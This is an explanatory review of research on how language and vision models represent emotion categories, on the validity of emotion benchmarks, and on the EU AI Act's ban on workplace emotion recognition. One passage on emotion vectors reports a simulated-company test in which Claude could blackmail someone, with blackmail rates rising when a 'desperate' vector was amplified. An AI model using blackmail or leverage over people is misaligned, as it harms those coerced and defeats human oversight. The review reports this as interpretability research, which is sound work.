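Naming the emotion in the prompt could have caused the uniformity, since a model might rate "guilt" from the word alone and ignore the scenario. When the researchers reran the models without the name, the ratios ranged from 1.47 to 2.01. These were still above the human ratio of about 1.31, even though people had seen the name.

Without the name, however, the models often did not use the researchers' category. Another language model read the models' descriptions of how they would feel and chose the closest of the 15 emotions. Its choice matched the intended emotion for 53% of scenarios on average. It never chose contempt for a scenario meant to evoke contempt, and it chose frustration for many scenarios meant to evoke other emotions. The models still had higher ratios than people on the scenarios that did match. People did not see the version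 without names, so we do not know how often they would have agreed with the intended emotions.

This method could have shown that the 15 categories were barely distinct, and people's ratings came fairly close to showing this. It could not have found a different set of categories, because the researchers had assigned every scenario to an emotion and removed ambiguous scenarios before anyone rated them. The distances also depend on the 17 appraisal questions, so questions based on another theory might produce a different gap.

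The researchers averaged ratings across people, so the comparison concerns variety between situations, not between individuals. Telling the models to answer as someone from Japan, Nigeria or another country did not detectably change their ratings. Giving them personalities lowered the ratio but usually moved their ratings further from people's.

### When the pattern appears in training

To find out when models acquire these categories, the researchers tested six saved versions of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, from successive stages of training. At the end of pretraining, its ratings already varied less within each emotion than people's did, but they also separated the emotions less. The separation increased most during mid-training, when the developers used material rich in reasoning. Post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers, made Olmo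 more decisive about which number to choose but barely changed the variation within emotions or the separation between them.

For this model, the results count against the idea that labelled emotion data in post-training created the sharp categories. The lack of variety within each emotion probably comes from language, since it was already there after pretraining. The researchers suggest that many writers describe a given emotion through the same typical situations.

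The source of the separation is less clear. The researchers describe the mid-training material as heavy on reasoning, not emotion, but they do not report searching it for emotion labels. Mid-training may also have helped the model understand the rating questions, and so revealed a separation the model had already learned. The result comes from one fairly small model, and other developers may train theirs differently.

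### Trees of emotion words

In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models arrange emotions in a hierarchy. GPT-4o wrote 5,000 descriptions of emotional situations. After each one, the researchers added the phrase "The emotion in this sentence is" and recorded the probability a model gave each of 135 emotion words. The words came from a 1987 study by the psychologist Phillip Shaver and colleagues, who had organised them into a hierarchy.

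The researchers then calculated a score $C_{ab}$ for each pair of words, which is high when the model considers both words likely for the same situations. They made word $b$ the parent of word $a$ if two conditions held, which simplify to

$$\frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ai}} > t \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i C_{bi} > \sum_i C_{ai}$$

The threshold $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose "optimism" has a total score of 10, "joy" has 40, and their shared score is 6. The shared score is 60% of optimism's total, so with a threshold of 0.3, joy becomes the parent of optimism.

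The largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, produced the most complex tree, with groups that resembled those of the 1987 study. GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, produced no meaningful tree.

The second condition makes the parent whichever word has the larger total, which will usually be the word the model uses more. A model that placed emotions on a smooth map with no levels could therefore still produce a tree if it used some words more than their neighbours. Okawa and colleagues also built a tree of wine aromas. They present this as evidence that the method works in other domains, but it also means a tree of emotions does not show anything special about emotion.

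The grouping is more informative because the rule did not force related words into the families people had assigned them. But it is still a result about words, since regardless of what emotions are, a model trained on English text should learn that "optimism" and "joy" suit similar situations.

Llama's accuracy depended heavily on how broad the categories were. GPT-4o wrote new scenarios for each of the 135 words without using the word itself. Llama chose the intended word only 15.2% of the time, but its answer fell into the right one of six broad families 87.1% of the time. A test that used only the six families would have missed most of Llama's errors.

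Llama's answers also changed with the persona it was given. When answering as an Asian person, it often labeled negative emotions "shame", and when answering as a physically disabled person, it wrongly chose "frustration" for 26.5% of all emotions. The model seems to have learned stereotypes about who feels what, which aren't part of any list of basic emotions.

### Emotion vectors in Claude and Gemma

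Other researchers have looked for emotion categories inside a model. The best-known study is by Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) describes that study's method and repeats part of it with another model.

The Anthropic team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 short stories, each about one of 171 emotions. As the model read the stories, the team recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The vector for emotion $e$ was the average activation for stories about that emotion minus the average over all the emotions:

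$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \bar{a}$$

The team also removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral dialogues. The vectors differed most along a valence dimension. For 45 words with human ratings, this dimension correlated with pleasantness at 0.81, and the next dimension correlated with arousal at 0.66.

The vectors also affected what Claude did. In a simulated company where Claude could blackmail somebody, strengthening the "desperate" vector and suppressing the "calm" one raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%. The opposite change reduced it to zero. The researchers concluded that Claude has "functional emotions", by which they don't mean that it feels anything.

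Subtracting averages gives a vector for every word on the list, so the number 171 reflects the length of the list and is not a finding. The same method would give a vector for stories about "being annoyed on a Tuesday". The arrangement of the vectors and their effects on behaviour are findings, because similar emotions could have had unrelated vectors and changing a vector could have done nothing.

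Hollowell applied the same method to the base version of Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, using new stories that Claude wrote to the same design. The results were similar. The main dimension correlated with pleasantness at 0.72, and the second correlated with arousal at 0.67. The base version has had no post-training, so labelled emotion data from that stage cannot explain the result. Post-training could still have influenced the stories, though, since Claude has been through it and may write about emotions in a more stereotyped way than people do.

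Some of the structure was present before Gemma had processed the stories in context. A language model first converts each word or part of a word into a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. Hollowell averaged the embeddings for each emotion's stories. The averages for "afraid" and "scared" had a similarity of 0.96, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. The main dimension's correlation with pleasantness was 0.48, while the correlation for arousal was only 0.18. Much of the arrangement therefore reflects which words appear in stories about each emotion, which is some of the strongest evidence for the language route.

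Other results depended on the researchers' choices. When Hollowell repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, arousal was no longer the second dimension in two sets out of three, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. More than half of the 171 emotions fell on the negative side of Gemma's valence dimension, but human ratings of the words predicted at least as many, so the imbalance came from the list of emotions. The researchers also chose the number of families, ten, into which the method sorted the emotions. Joy, anger and fear were fairly stable, but many other emotions changed families when the program started from a different random point.

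The finer distinctions were hard to see in ordinary text. Hollowell ran the vectors on 47,274 documents and examined the 20 passages that activated each one most strongly. The vectors for 16 fear-related words yielded 320 passages but only 72 distinct activation peaks, because different vectors often peaked at the same place in the text. At their strongest activations, the fear vectors behaved much like a single detector for mentions of a racing heart.

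### Are the models too uniform?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, object to treating such vectors as evidence of emotional states. They argue that human emotions have no consistent signature in the brain, since brain activity during fear varies between people and occasions. They therefore interpret a consistent fear vector as a representation of the word's meaning rather than a state of fear.

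Their conclusion fits the evidence from embeddings, but the contrast with people is not quite fair. The Anthropic method averages over more than a thousand stories per emotion, so it produces one vector even if the stories activate the model in very different ways. Averaging many brain scans of frightened people would also give one pattern. A better comparison would measure how much the activations vary from story to story.

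*Too Categorical to be Human* comes closer because it measures variety in people and models with the same questions. It finds less variety in the models, which supports Goldenberg and Gross. But people and models both rated imagined situations, so the study compares how they understand emotion words, not what happens in them during an emotion. Basic-emotion researchers also expect people's responses to vary.

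### Writers' own emotion words

Most of the text in these experiments came from language models. *Fluent but Unfeeling* instead used 33,679 Reddit posts in which people stated their own emotions. A program searched for phrases such as "I feel" followed by one of 271 emotion words and hid the emotion word. Fourteen models then had to fill in the missing word. The posts averaged 259 words and included 251 of the 271 emotion words.

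The writers chose these self-report labels freely. The models could also answer with any word, so the test could reveal categories outside a short list. They rarely gave the writer's exact word, but some gave words with a related meaning. The newest models in the test date from 2024, so current ones may do better.

The researchers reintroduced basic emotions when they scored the answers. To give credit for near misses, they converted both the model's word and the writer's into scores for Plutchik's eight basic emotions and for positive and negative sentiment. They found that some models captured the basic emotions underlying a more complex one even when they missed the writer's word. That conclusion assumes that complex emotions are made of basic ones. If the researchers had scored appraisals instead, they might have described the same answers as agreeing on how uncertain or controllable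 the situation was.

The test also partly measures vocabulary. In one example, the hidden word is "afraid", but the writer says later in the post that they are "scared". A model can fill the gap from the synonym alone, without inferring how someone in the writer's position would feel. Success would show that the model uses emotion words as English speakers do, which it could have learned from ordinary text.

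### Faces and video

For vision-language models, the language and label routes partly overlap, because developers train these models on web pictures and the text that accompanies them. A caption such as "angry woman" labels a picture much as the search terms used to build FER2013 did, even though nobody wrote it as a label.

*Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognize emotions better when people write about them more. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, both since superseded. The researchers used 495 video clips, 45 from each of the 11 categories in the MAFW dataset. They compared each model's F1 score for a category with how often the category's name appears in Google Books, which they used as a substitute for the unpublished training data.

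The correlation was 0.79 for Gemini and 0.80 for Qwen in English, and 0.63 and 0.75 with Chinese books. The language route predicts this, but there were only 11 categories, and emotions with common names may also have more recognisable facial expressions. Helplessness, for example, has no expression as obvious as a smile is for happiness.

The researchers' own comparison makes the explanation less certain. They also trained two video classifiers on MAFW's labels and tested them. These classifiers do not use language, so books cannot have influenced them directly. One, MAE-DFER, had an F1 of 0.70 for happiness but only 0.18 for contempt and 0.22 for disappointment. Happiness was common in its labelled training clips and the other two were rare, so the uneven label scheme may explain the gap, although some expressions may be harder to recognise.

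Agarwal and colleagues also found that shuffling a video's frames made little difference to the vision-language models' accuracy. The models seem to have treated each clip as a set of still pictures, so they would miss anything an expression conveys through its timing.

The clips in *Chehre* are labelled using students' descriptions of emoji instead of a fixed list of basic emotions. The 203 students acted out 40 facial emoji and wrote what each one meant to them. Three researchers merged these descriptions into at most six labels per emoji, which could include attitudes and bodily states as well as emotions. To protect the students' privacy, a program transferred their movements to artificial faces. About 30 other people then rated how well each label fitted each of the final 2,111 clips.

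Because the raters often disagreed, the creators tested whether six vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, could reproduce the whole range of answers instead of only the most popular one. Giving a model different personas helped it match the variety in people's ratings. For example, a model told to be unfriendly and dominant dropped "amazed" and "excited" from its description of a face and kept only "surprised".

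This suggests that the models do not attach one fixed emotion to each face, at least when the prompt encourages them to vary their answers. But the models, like the raters, could choose only from the labels for that emoji or answer "none". The labels came from students' everyday words, so a good score would show that a model describes faces as these students do. The experiment does not show what the models would have said without a list, or whether emotion datasets shaped their answers.

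None of these studies traces a general model's categories to a particular emotion dataset. Developers could test for such a link by training two copies of a vision-language model that differ only in whether their later training includes faces labelled with basic emotions. Both copies would then generate free-form descriptions of new faces. If only the copy trained on the labels described scowling faces as "angry" rather than "scowling", the label scheme would be the likely cause.

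## What may be concluded from a benchmark score or a system's output?

A benchmark score measures how well a model predicted the labels of one set of test examples. People usually want to conclude more, for instance that the model recognises anger, or that a particular employee is angry. These conclusions need assumptions that the score cannot justify.

### From a score to a person

Educational testers face the same problem. If a pupil gets 18 out of 20 sums right, a teacher who concludes that the pupil is good at arithmetic assumes that those sums were a fair sample of it. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, therefore treats validity as a property of the conclusion drawn from a score rather than of the test. Whoever draws the conclusion has to state its assumptions and give evidence for them.

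Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply this argument-based account to machine learning. They summarise it as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of models, $A$ for the assumptions and $I$ for the conclusion. If an assumption is false, the conclusion may still be true, but the scores no longer support it. The table applies the approach to a model that labels faces.

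| Conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The model would do about as well on similar faces | The test faces played no part in building the model, are a random sample from the same source, and are numerous enough |
| It would do about as well on other datasets | Its performance holds up when the pictures, people or annotators change, and under other reasonable ways of scoring |
| It can recognise anger | The categories, examples and scoring method capture what recognising anger means |
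| This employee is angry | The model's output is a good guide to felt anger in people like her, in situations like hers |

Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguish three kinds of inference from a benchmark score. Generalisation extends the result to similar examples, extrapolation to other datasets, and conceptualisation to the ability the benchmark is said to measure. They do not discuss inferences about one person's feelings, which a manager makes whenever he acts on the output of emotion-recognition software about an employee. A model that is accurate on average could still be unreliable for somebody whose face rests in a frown, or in an office where hardly anybody is angry.

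Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that became the standard test of image classification. When other researchers rebuilt it by following the original procedure, existing models did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. The new data therefore supported the claim that one model was better than another, but not the exact scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing a conclusion in this way when the evidence for the broader one is weak.

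Rankings are probably safer for emotion models too, if the claim is about predicting labels. They are less safe as evidence that a model recognises felt anger, because a model can rank higher by reproducing the annotators' mistakes more closely than other models do.

### Why a shared label scheme hides mistakes

Engineers usually divide one labelled dataset into a training set and a test set. The model's error on $n$ test faces is

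$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\bigl(f(x_i),\,y_i\bigr)$$

where $x_i$ is a face, $y_i$ is its label, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch. With enough independent test faces, this average comes close to the error on all faces from the same source.

The calculation does not include what the people felt. The model learns P(label | input) from the training set, and the test set measures only whether it has learned this, so all the conditions for generalisation can hold even when the labels are wrong.

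Testing the model on a second dataset with the same categories is more demanding. Success there suggests that the model does not depend on one photographer's lighting or one search engine's results, which gives some support for extrapolating to other images. But if both groups of annotators believed that a scowl means anger, both scores would reflect the same mistake. The claim that a model recognises anger therefore needs some evidence that does not depend on the annotators' assumptions.

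The problem is milder in ImageNet because a dog breeder could correct the annotators if they confused two breeds of terrier in both the training and the test pictures. Nobody has comparable authority to decide whether a stranger in a photograph was angry.

### Low scores need an argument too

A bad score also does not, by itself, show that an outcome is inherently unpredictable. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used surveys of more than 4,200 families to predict how American teenagers' lives had turned out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, the best models scored 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades.

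According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, that inference would require models varied enough, and data plentiful enough, for the best of the models to come close to the best possible one. The survey would also have to include everything relevant. But it had 12,942 variables, about three times the number of families, and later interviews revealed influences it had missed, such as one child's strong network outside her immediate family. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these outcomes are hard to predict from the data researchers usually have.

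For the same reason, a model's failure to predict emotion ratings doesn't show that the faces lack the information, or even that the model has failed to pick it up. A recent dispute about the EmoNet-Face benchmark centered on whether a model had picked up the information.

### Forty emotions and four experts

In *EMONET-FACE*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) set out to replace the short list of basic emotions with a much finer one. They had GPT-4 extract emotion nouns from the *Handbook of Emotions*, then worked with psychologists to group the resulting 170 terms into 40 categories. These include bodily and mental states such as fatigue, intoxication and concentration. The team favours constructed-emotion theory and does not claim that the categories are biologically universal.

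The faces came from image generators. A typical prompt described a close-up of a person of a given age, sex and ethnicity who seemed to be feeling an emotion such as amusement. This let the researchers balance the portraits demographically and avoid using photographs of real people. They discarded portraits with visual faults or ambiguous expressions, so the collection probably contains fewer hard cases than everyday life.

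The test set has 2,500 portraits. Four psychology experts rated each one for all 40 categories, from 0 (absent) to 7 (as intense as possible). The researchers measured agreement with quadratic-weighted kappa, which amounts to

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference between two raters}}{\text{mean squared difference expected by chance}}$$

Like Cohen's kappa, it is 0 at chance and 1 at perfect agreement. Because it squares the differences, ratings four points apart count 16 times as heavily as ratings one point apart.

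Agreement between two experts averaged 0.20. Schuhmann and colleagues call this moderate, which overstates it. On a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, the experts agreed most on elation (0.58), amusement (0.56) and anger (0.46). For concentration, alpha was −0.02, so these experts could not be relied on to agree about whether a person in a portrait was concentrating.

Schuhmann and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguous faces rather than careless experts, because agreement varied so much between categories. That is plausible, since careless raters should have disagreed about elation too. But the experts may also have understood words such as "contemplation" differently, and kappa tends to be low for categories raters seldom use.

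The team tested several vision-language models by asking each to write a list of ratings. They concluded that, on average, such models were not reliably better than random guessing. A model they trained for the task agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. They caution that this model may be imitating human judgements without understanding the emotions behind them.

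### Changing how the model answers

*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the apparent failure to the benchmark's prompts. One of the two prompts required exactly 25 emotions for every face. A model that detected three emotions had to list 22 more, and the scoring compared each addition with the experts' zeros. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.001 with this prompt on the five categories in the paper's main comparison. With the other prompt, which had no such requirement, it named about five emotions per face and scored 0.432.

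The prompt does not fully explain the scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.527 even though its prompt required 25 emotions, because it still varied the number from face to face. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored zero even with the more lenient prompt.

Hallmen and colleagues then tested eleven smaller models whose internal probabilities they could read. They kept the benchmark's portraits, ratings and measure of agreement, but replaced the written list with one question per category, such as "Does this face express Elation?" For each question they calculated

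$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

from the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word. This preserves information that a list leaves out. In one case, a model's list omitted elation, which three of the four experts had seen in the portrait. The model's probability for elation was only about 1%, but that was higher than for 84% of the other portraits.

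To compare these probabilities with ratings from 0 to 7, the researchers matched the two by rank. If a tenth of the experts' ratings for elation were 5 or higher, the tenth of portraits with the highest probabilities would receive ratings of 5 or higher. They worked out the conversion on half the portraits and applied it to the other half, so no portrait's own ratings could influence its score.

The main comparison covers the five categories on which the experts agreed most: elation, amusement, anger, surprise and gratitude. The researchers chose these categories before scoring any model, reasoning that a model cannot be judged against experts who hardly agree.

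| Ratings compared with one expert's | Agreement, five categories |
|---|---|
| Eleven models, written lists | 0.425 |
| Another expert | 0.468 |
| Eleven models, yes-probabilities | 0.553 |
| The benchmark's specially trained model (smaller version) | 0.555 |
| The average of three other experts | 0.563 |

When scored by the probability they assigned to "yes", all eleven models agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did. This also held across all 40 categories, where agreement between two experts was only 0.202. Three models significantly outperformed the smaller version of the benchmark's own model on the five main categories without being trained for the task. The original verdict on vision-language models was therefore too harsh, at least for these portraits.

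The yes-or-no format itself did not cause the improvement. In a smaller test on 500 portraits, asking for a single digit from 0 to 7, one category at a time, produced about half of it. Using the model's probabilities for all eight digits, instead of only the digit it printed, produced nearly all the rest.

The comparison with experts also depends on the conversion between scales. When the researchers multiplied each probability by seven and rounded it, the models averaged 0.415, still slightly better than the equivalent figure for written lists (0.394) but below the experts. Matching ranks did not favour models over people, since an expert whose ratings went through the same conversion agreed with the others at 0.476. But rank matching requires expert ratings for every category, which anyone using the method on a new collection of faces would first have to gather.

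### Better than an expert?

Agreeing with an expert more closely than another expert does is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose that each expert's rating combines an impression that all of them share with an independent personal quirk, and that the quirks are equally large. Averaging several experts removes some of the quirks. If two experts agree at $r$, the average of $k$ experts should agree with a further expert at roughly

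$$r_k = r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}}$$

With $r$ at 0.468, the average of two experts' ratings should correlate with another expert's rating at about 0.55, and the average of three at about 0.58, which is close to the 0.563 that Hallmen and colleagues measured for three. A model that matched the experts' shared impression perfectly would reach about 0.68. By this rough calculation, the models predict an expert's rating about as well as the average of two other experts would. Only one of the eleven models did significantly better than the average of three experts, and six did significantly worse.

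The models may have come close to the experts' shared impression without recognising people's feelings any better than the experts do, because that impression includes any mistakes the experts have in common.

Nobody can look for such mistakes in this benchmark, because the people in the portraits do not exist and never felt anything. The prompt for a portrait cannot substitute for a person's feelings, because it only instructs an image generator, whereas an actor given a similar instruction might have felt something while following it. Image generators, like vision-language models, also learn from captioned pictures, so a portrait generated from the word "anger" probably resembles what captions call anger. That could make these faces unusually easy for vision-language models to interpret in the expected way.

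Hallmen and colleagues also tested the models on 2,052 real photographs of people posing one of six expressions. Reading probabilities raised the models' average accuracy by only three percentage points, and two models did worse. When the researchers left out the neutral faces, the average gain disappeared. This doesn't extend the main result to real faces, but it doesn't refute that result, because the task was different: each photograph had one correct answer, and intensity did not count. The correct answer was the requested pose, so this test did not measure felt emotion either, as the researchers acknowledge.

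### Benchmarks with contested definitions

Researchers outside the study of emotion also test models against disputed concepts. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the concept had several possible definitions or no clear one. So roughly 37% of all the benchmarks had a contested definition, and about another 22% had no definition.

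Readers who prefer another definition can discount the score accordingly, so a contested definition is not a fault in itself. It is more worrying that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same article agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance).

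Bean and colleagues also warn that a required answer format can distort a score. They found that 21.1% of the benchmarks required some form of structured output, and they recommend testing separately whether a model can produce the format. Such a test might have revealed the problem with requiring 25 emotions in EmoNet-Face before anyone concluded that the models could not interpret faces.

### When perception is what matters

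Perceived-emotion labels are best justified in tasks where the user wants to know how a face will look to other people. Schuhmann and colleagues give the example of AI avatars, whose expressions have to be legible to the people they talk to. An animated character has no true feelings, so an animator who wants it to look grateful needs to know whether viewers will see gratitude, and viewers' judgements are direct evidence of that.

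People sometimes need to know how others would read a face. Someone rehearsing a speech may want to know whether they look bored, a casting director whether an audience will find an actor's grief convincing, and a blind person in a meeting which colleague others would describe as annoyed. These readings have consequences even when they are wrong, since a person who looks hostile may be treated as hostile.

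Supporters of basic-emotion theory and of constructed-emotion theory can both accept using a model to predict how viewers will judge a face, because this use does not depend on why viewers agree. The prediction is also easy to check by showing the face to new viewers and asking them. A model that predicts the average of several raters, as the models of Hallmen and colleagues partly did, could save an animator the cost of a panel.

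Such a model still needs labels from viewers like its intended audience. In the JAFFE study, most Japanese participants saw anger in a pose where most Americans did not, so the Japanese labels would have misled an animator with an American audience. The annotators should also see the face in a similar setting to the audience, and the model's output should show how divided they were. For 35 of EmoNet-Face's 40 categories, agreement between two experts averaged only 0.163. For a face in one of those categories, the most accurate prediction may be that viewers will disagree.

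### When an employer wants to know

Suppose a call-centre manager runs the same model on the staff's webcams, and it labels a woman "angry" while she frowns at a confusing form. The label may be right as a prediction of what an observer would say about a picture of her face. But the manager wants to know whether she is angry with the customers. For that, he needs evidence about how often employees who frown like this during calls are angry, which the benchmark doesn't contain.

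Her colleagues might also mistake her frown for anger, but they can see the form and ask her what is wrong. People could give the model's output more weight than a colleague's hunch, even though it is based on less information.

Even a correct inference would not settle whether the manager should act on it. Following Kane, Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions for basing decisions on scores. The decision rule must reflect the costs and benefits of acting, be fair to different groups, and avoid harmful effects on the system as a whole. They stress that a valid interpretation does not by itself justify a use, and that rejecting a use does not show the interpretation to be wrong.

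Emotion monitoring could fail all three conditions. A false alarm might cost an employee her bonus, while a missed case costs the company very little. If the model misreads smiles more often in some racial groups, employees in those groups would face more false alarms. And if employees know that they are rewarded for smiling, they will smile more, so their smiles will be even weaker evidence of how they feel.

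### The ban in European workplaces and schools

The European Union's AI Act prohibits the sale and use of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this ban, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025). All the Act's original prohibitions, including this one, have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

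Lawmakers set out their reasons in Recital 44 of the Act's preamble. They express serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, because expressions vary between cultures, between situations and within one person. The main shortcomings they list are "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability", which correspond to three of the four criteria in Barrett and colleagues' review. These concerns do not commit the law to constructed-emotion theory, since basic-emotion researchers also accept that people express the same emotion in different ways.

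The preamble also gives reasons unrelated to accuracy. Emotion recognition is intrusive, and employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor. A perfectly accurate system would remove the scientific objection, but it would be more intrusive than an inaccurate one.

*EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains how the European Commission interprets the ban. The Commission notes in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The table gives some of the guidelines' examples.

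| Use | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice | Yes |
| An employer uses emotion recognition in recruitment or a probationary period | Yes |
| A school infers pupils' interest and attention | Yes |
| An employer monitors staff for burnout or depression | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger by voice | No, because they are not its workers |
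| A broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile | No, because it does not infer an emotion |
| A program infers emotion from the wording of an article | No, because text is not biometric data |
| A device warns a driver who seems tired | No, because fatigue is a physical state |
| An employee with autism uses emotion recognition as an aid | No, under the medical exception |

The broadcaster's case shows that the European Commission separates a movement from its interpretation, much as FACS does. Software may report that an employee is smiling but may not infer that she is happy. An employer probably could not avoid the ban by claiming to predict only perceived emotion, because the guidelines also apply it to finding that someone is showing an angry attitude.

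The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers therapy with certified medical devices and help for people who are autistic, blind or deaf. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. For instance, an employer may measure stress in someone who operates dangerous machinery, but may not use the results to judge that person's performance. A system allowed under an exception may still be inaccurate, so a stress detector on a factory floor needs the same evidence of validity as one in an office.

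The scope of the ban mostly reflects power relations rather than scientific evidence. The guidelines allow a supermarket to use cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery, if it has safeguards and does not track its staff. The evidence for reading a customer's intentions from a face is no better than the evidence for reading an employee's feelings.

### The rules in late 2026

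Outside workplaces and schools, the Act classifies emotion recognition as high-risk, which places extra obligations on those who sell and use it. These obligations are not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the law postponed the rules for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 and added two bans on AI-generated sexual material.

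The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to tell people when a system is analysing their emotions, which National Law Review lists among the requirements that apply from 2 August 2026. A shop in the EU that scans customers' faces for signs of anger therefore has to tell them, and data-protection law already applies to it, but it has more than a year before it must meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

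Employers and schools that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision as highly fragmented, so enforcement may differ between countries. On 31 July 2026 the Commission announced that enforcement of the rules on prohibited practices would begin on 2 August (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share responsibility for enforcement.

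## Do other disputed label schemes have the same problem?

People who object to an emotion label may doubt the category, the signal used to infer it, or where its boundary lies. Emotion labels are open to all three doubts, so it is hard to tell how much damage each underlying problem does. One doubt dominates in each of three other kinds of dataset: personality types, faces said to reveal criminality or sexual orientation, and diagnoses of depression.

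### Personality types from people's posts

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator sorts people into 16 types by four either-or choices: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. Employers use it in hiring, but *Personality Profiling* (2023) notes that psychologists question its validity and reliability. One objection is that most people fall near the middle of each scale, so the types separate people who are nearly alike.

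Researchers who want to predict personality types from writing often use a dataset posted on Kaggle in 2017. It contains up to 50 recent posts from each of 8,675 members of PersonalityCafe, a forum about the subject, and the labels are the types members gave themselves. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) points out that people who declare a type online have often not taken the official test. They may have relied on a free quiz or descriptions of the types.

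Accuracy on these data is easy to misread because 86% of people in the training portion are labelled "intuitive" and 77% "introverted". A program that gave everyone those labels would seem to do well. *Psycholinguistic Tripartite Graph Network for Personality Detection* (2021) uses macro-F1 for this reason. It also deletes words that match the type labels before training.

Deleting those words does not remove every clue. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better* that people also revealed their labels through forum shorthand for particular traits and scores from other personality tests. They reported label leakage of 31.21% in the Kaggle data, 16.56% in a Reddit collection and 0.62% in a Twitter collection, but did not specify whether these are percentages of posts or of people. A model can use such clues to predict the label without learning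 anything about how introverts write.

The team removed the clues from 286 samples of posts and had three trained annotators judge the writers' types from the remaining text. They classed about 29% of the original labels as incorrect. But the annotators knew the writers only from their posts and agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of 0.46 to 0.55). They also changed more people from introvert to extravert than the reverse, which the team attributes to the interactive nature of social media. The new labels record the personality that readers perceive, and a shy person can write chatty posts. AffectNet's labels similarly record the emotion that viewers perceive.

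Li, Guan and colleagues also replaced the either-or labels with scores between 0 and 1, and found more people in the middle than at the extremes. Critics of personality types would expect this, but annotators could choose a milder rating either because a trait was weak or because they were unsure of their judgement. The scores were hard to predict. Even with the best of four prompts, GPT-4o, since superseded, had a larger root-mean-square error on three of the four scales than a program that gave everyone the average score.

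The researchers ran one test that went beyond the labels. They had a language model guess a writer's personality type from a post, then use the guess to help judge whether the writer was under severe stress. Accuracy was 72.13% without a type, 73.36% with an either-or type and 74.00% with scores. The gain is small, and because the guess came from the same post, it added no new facts about the writer. Another way of describing personality might have helped just as much.

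Cleaner data would fix the leaks but would not show that people fall into 16 types. A supporter of Myers-Briggs could reply that a type describes someone's preferences, which may not show in forum posts. If so, the annotators' corrections are weak evidence against the types, and a model's performance is weak evidence either way.

### Criminality and sexual orientation from faces

A court conviction is a recorded fact, and most people can state their own sexual orientation. The disputed claim is that either can be inferred from a face.

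In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang reported that a neural network could distinguish criminals from non-criminals with 89.51% accuracy. They used 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men. The 730 "criminals" included 330 wanted suspects, so some of the labels did not record a conviction. Wu and Zhang later conceded in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (2016) that treating convictions as ground truth was "a serious oversight".

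The photographs also came from different sources. Those of criminals were government-issued, while most of the others were official portraits from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents. Wu and Zhang cropped the pictures to the face and tried to stop the network from using differences between cameras. But they could not control for social class, and they speculate that accuracy would fall if they could.

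They defend the result by noting that their classifiers failed when they assigned the labels at random. This is evidence against overfitting, in which a model memorises chance patterns in a small sample. It does not rule out that the classifiers learned differences between the sources, because randomising the labels removes their link to the source as well as any link to criminality.

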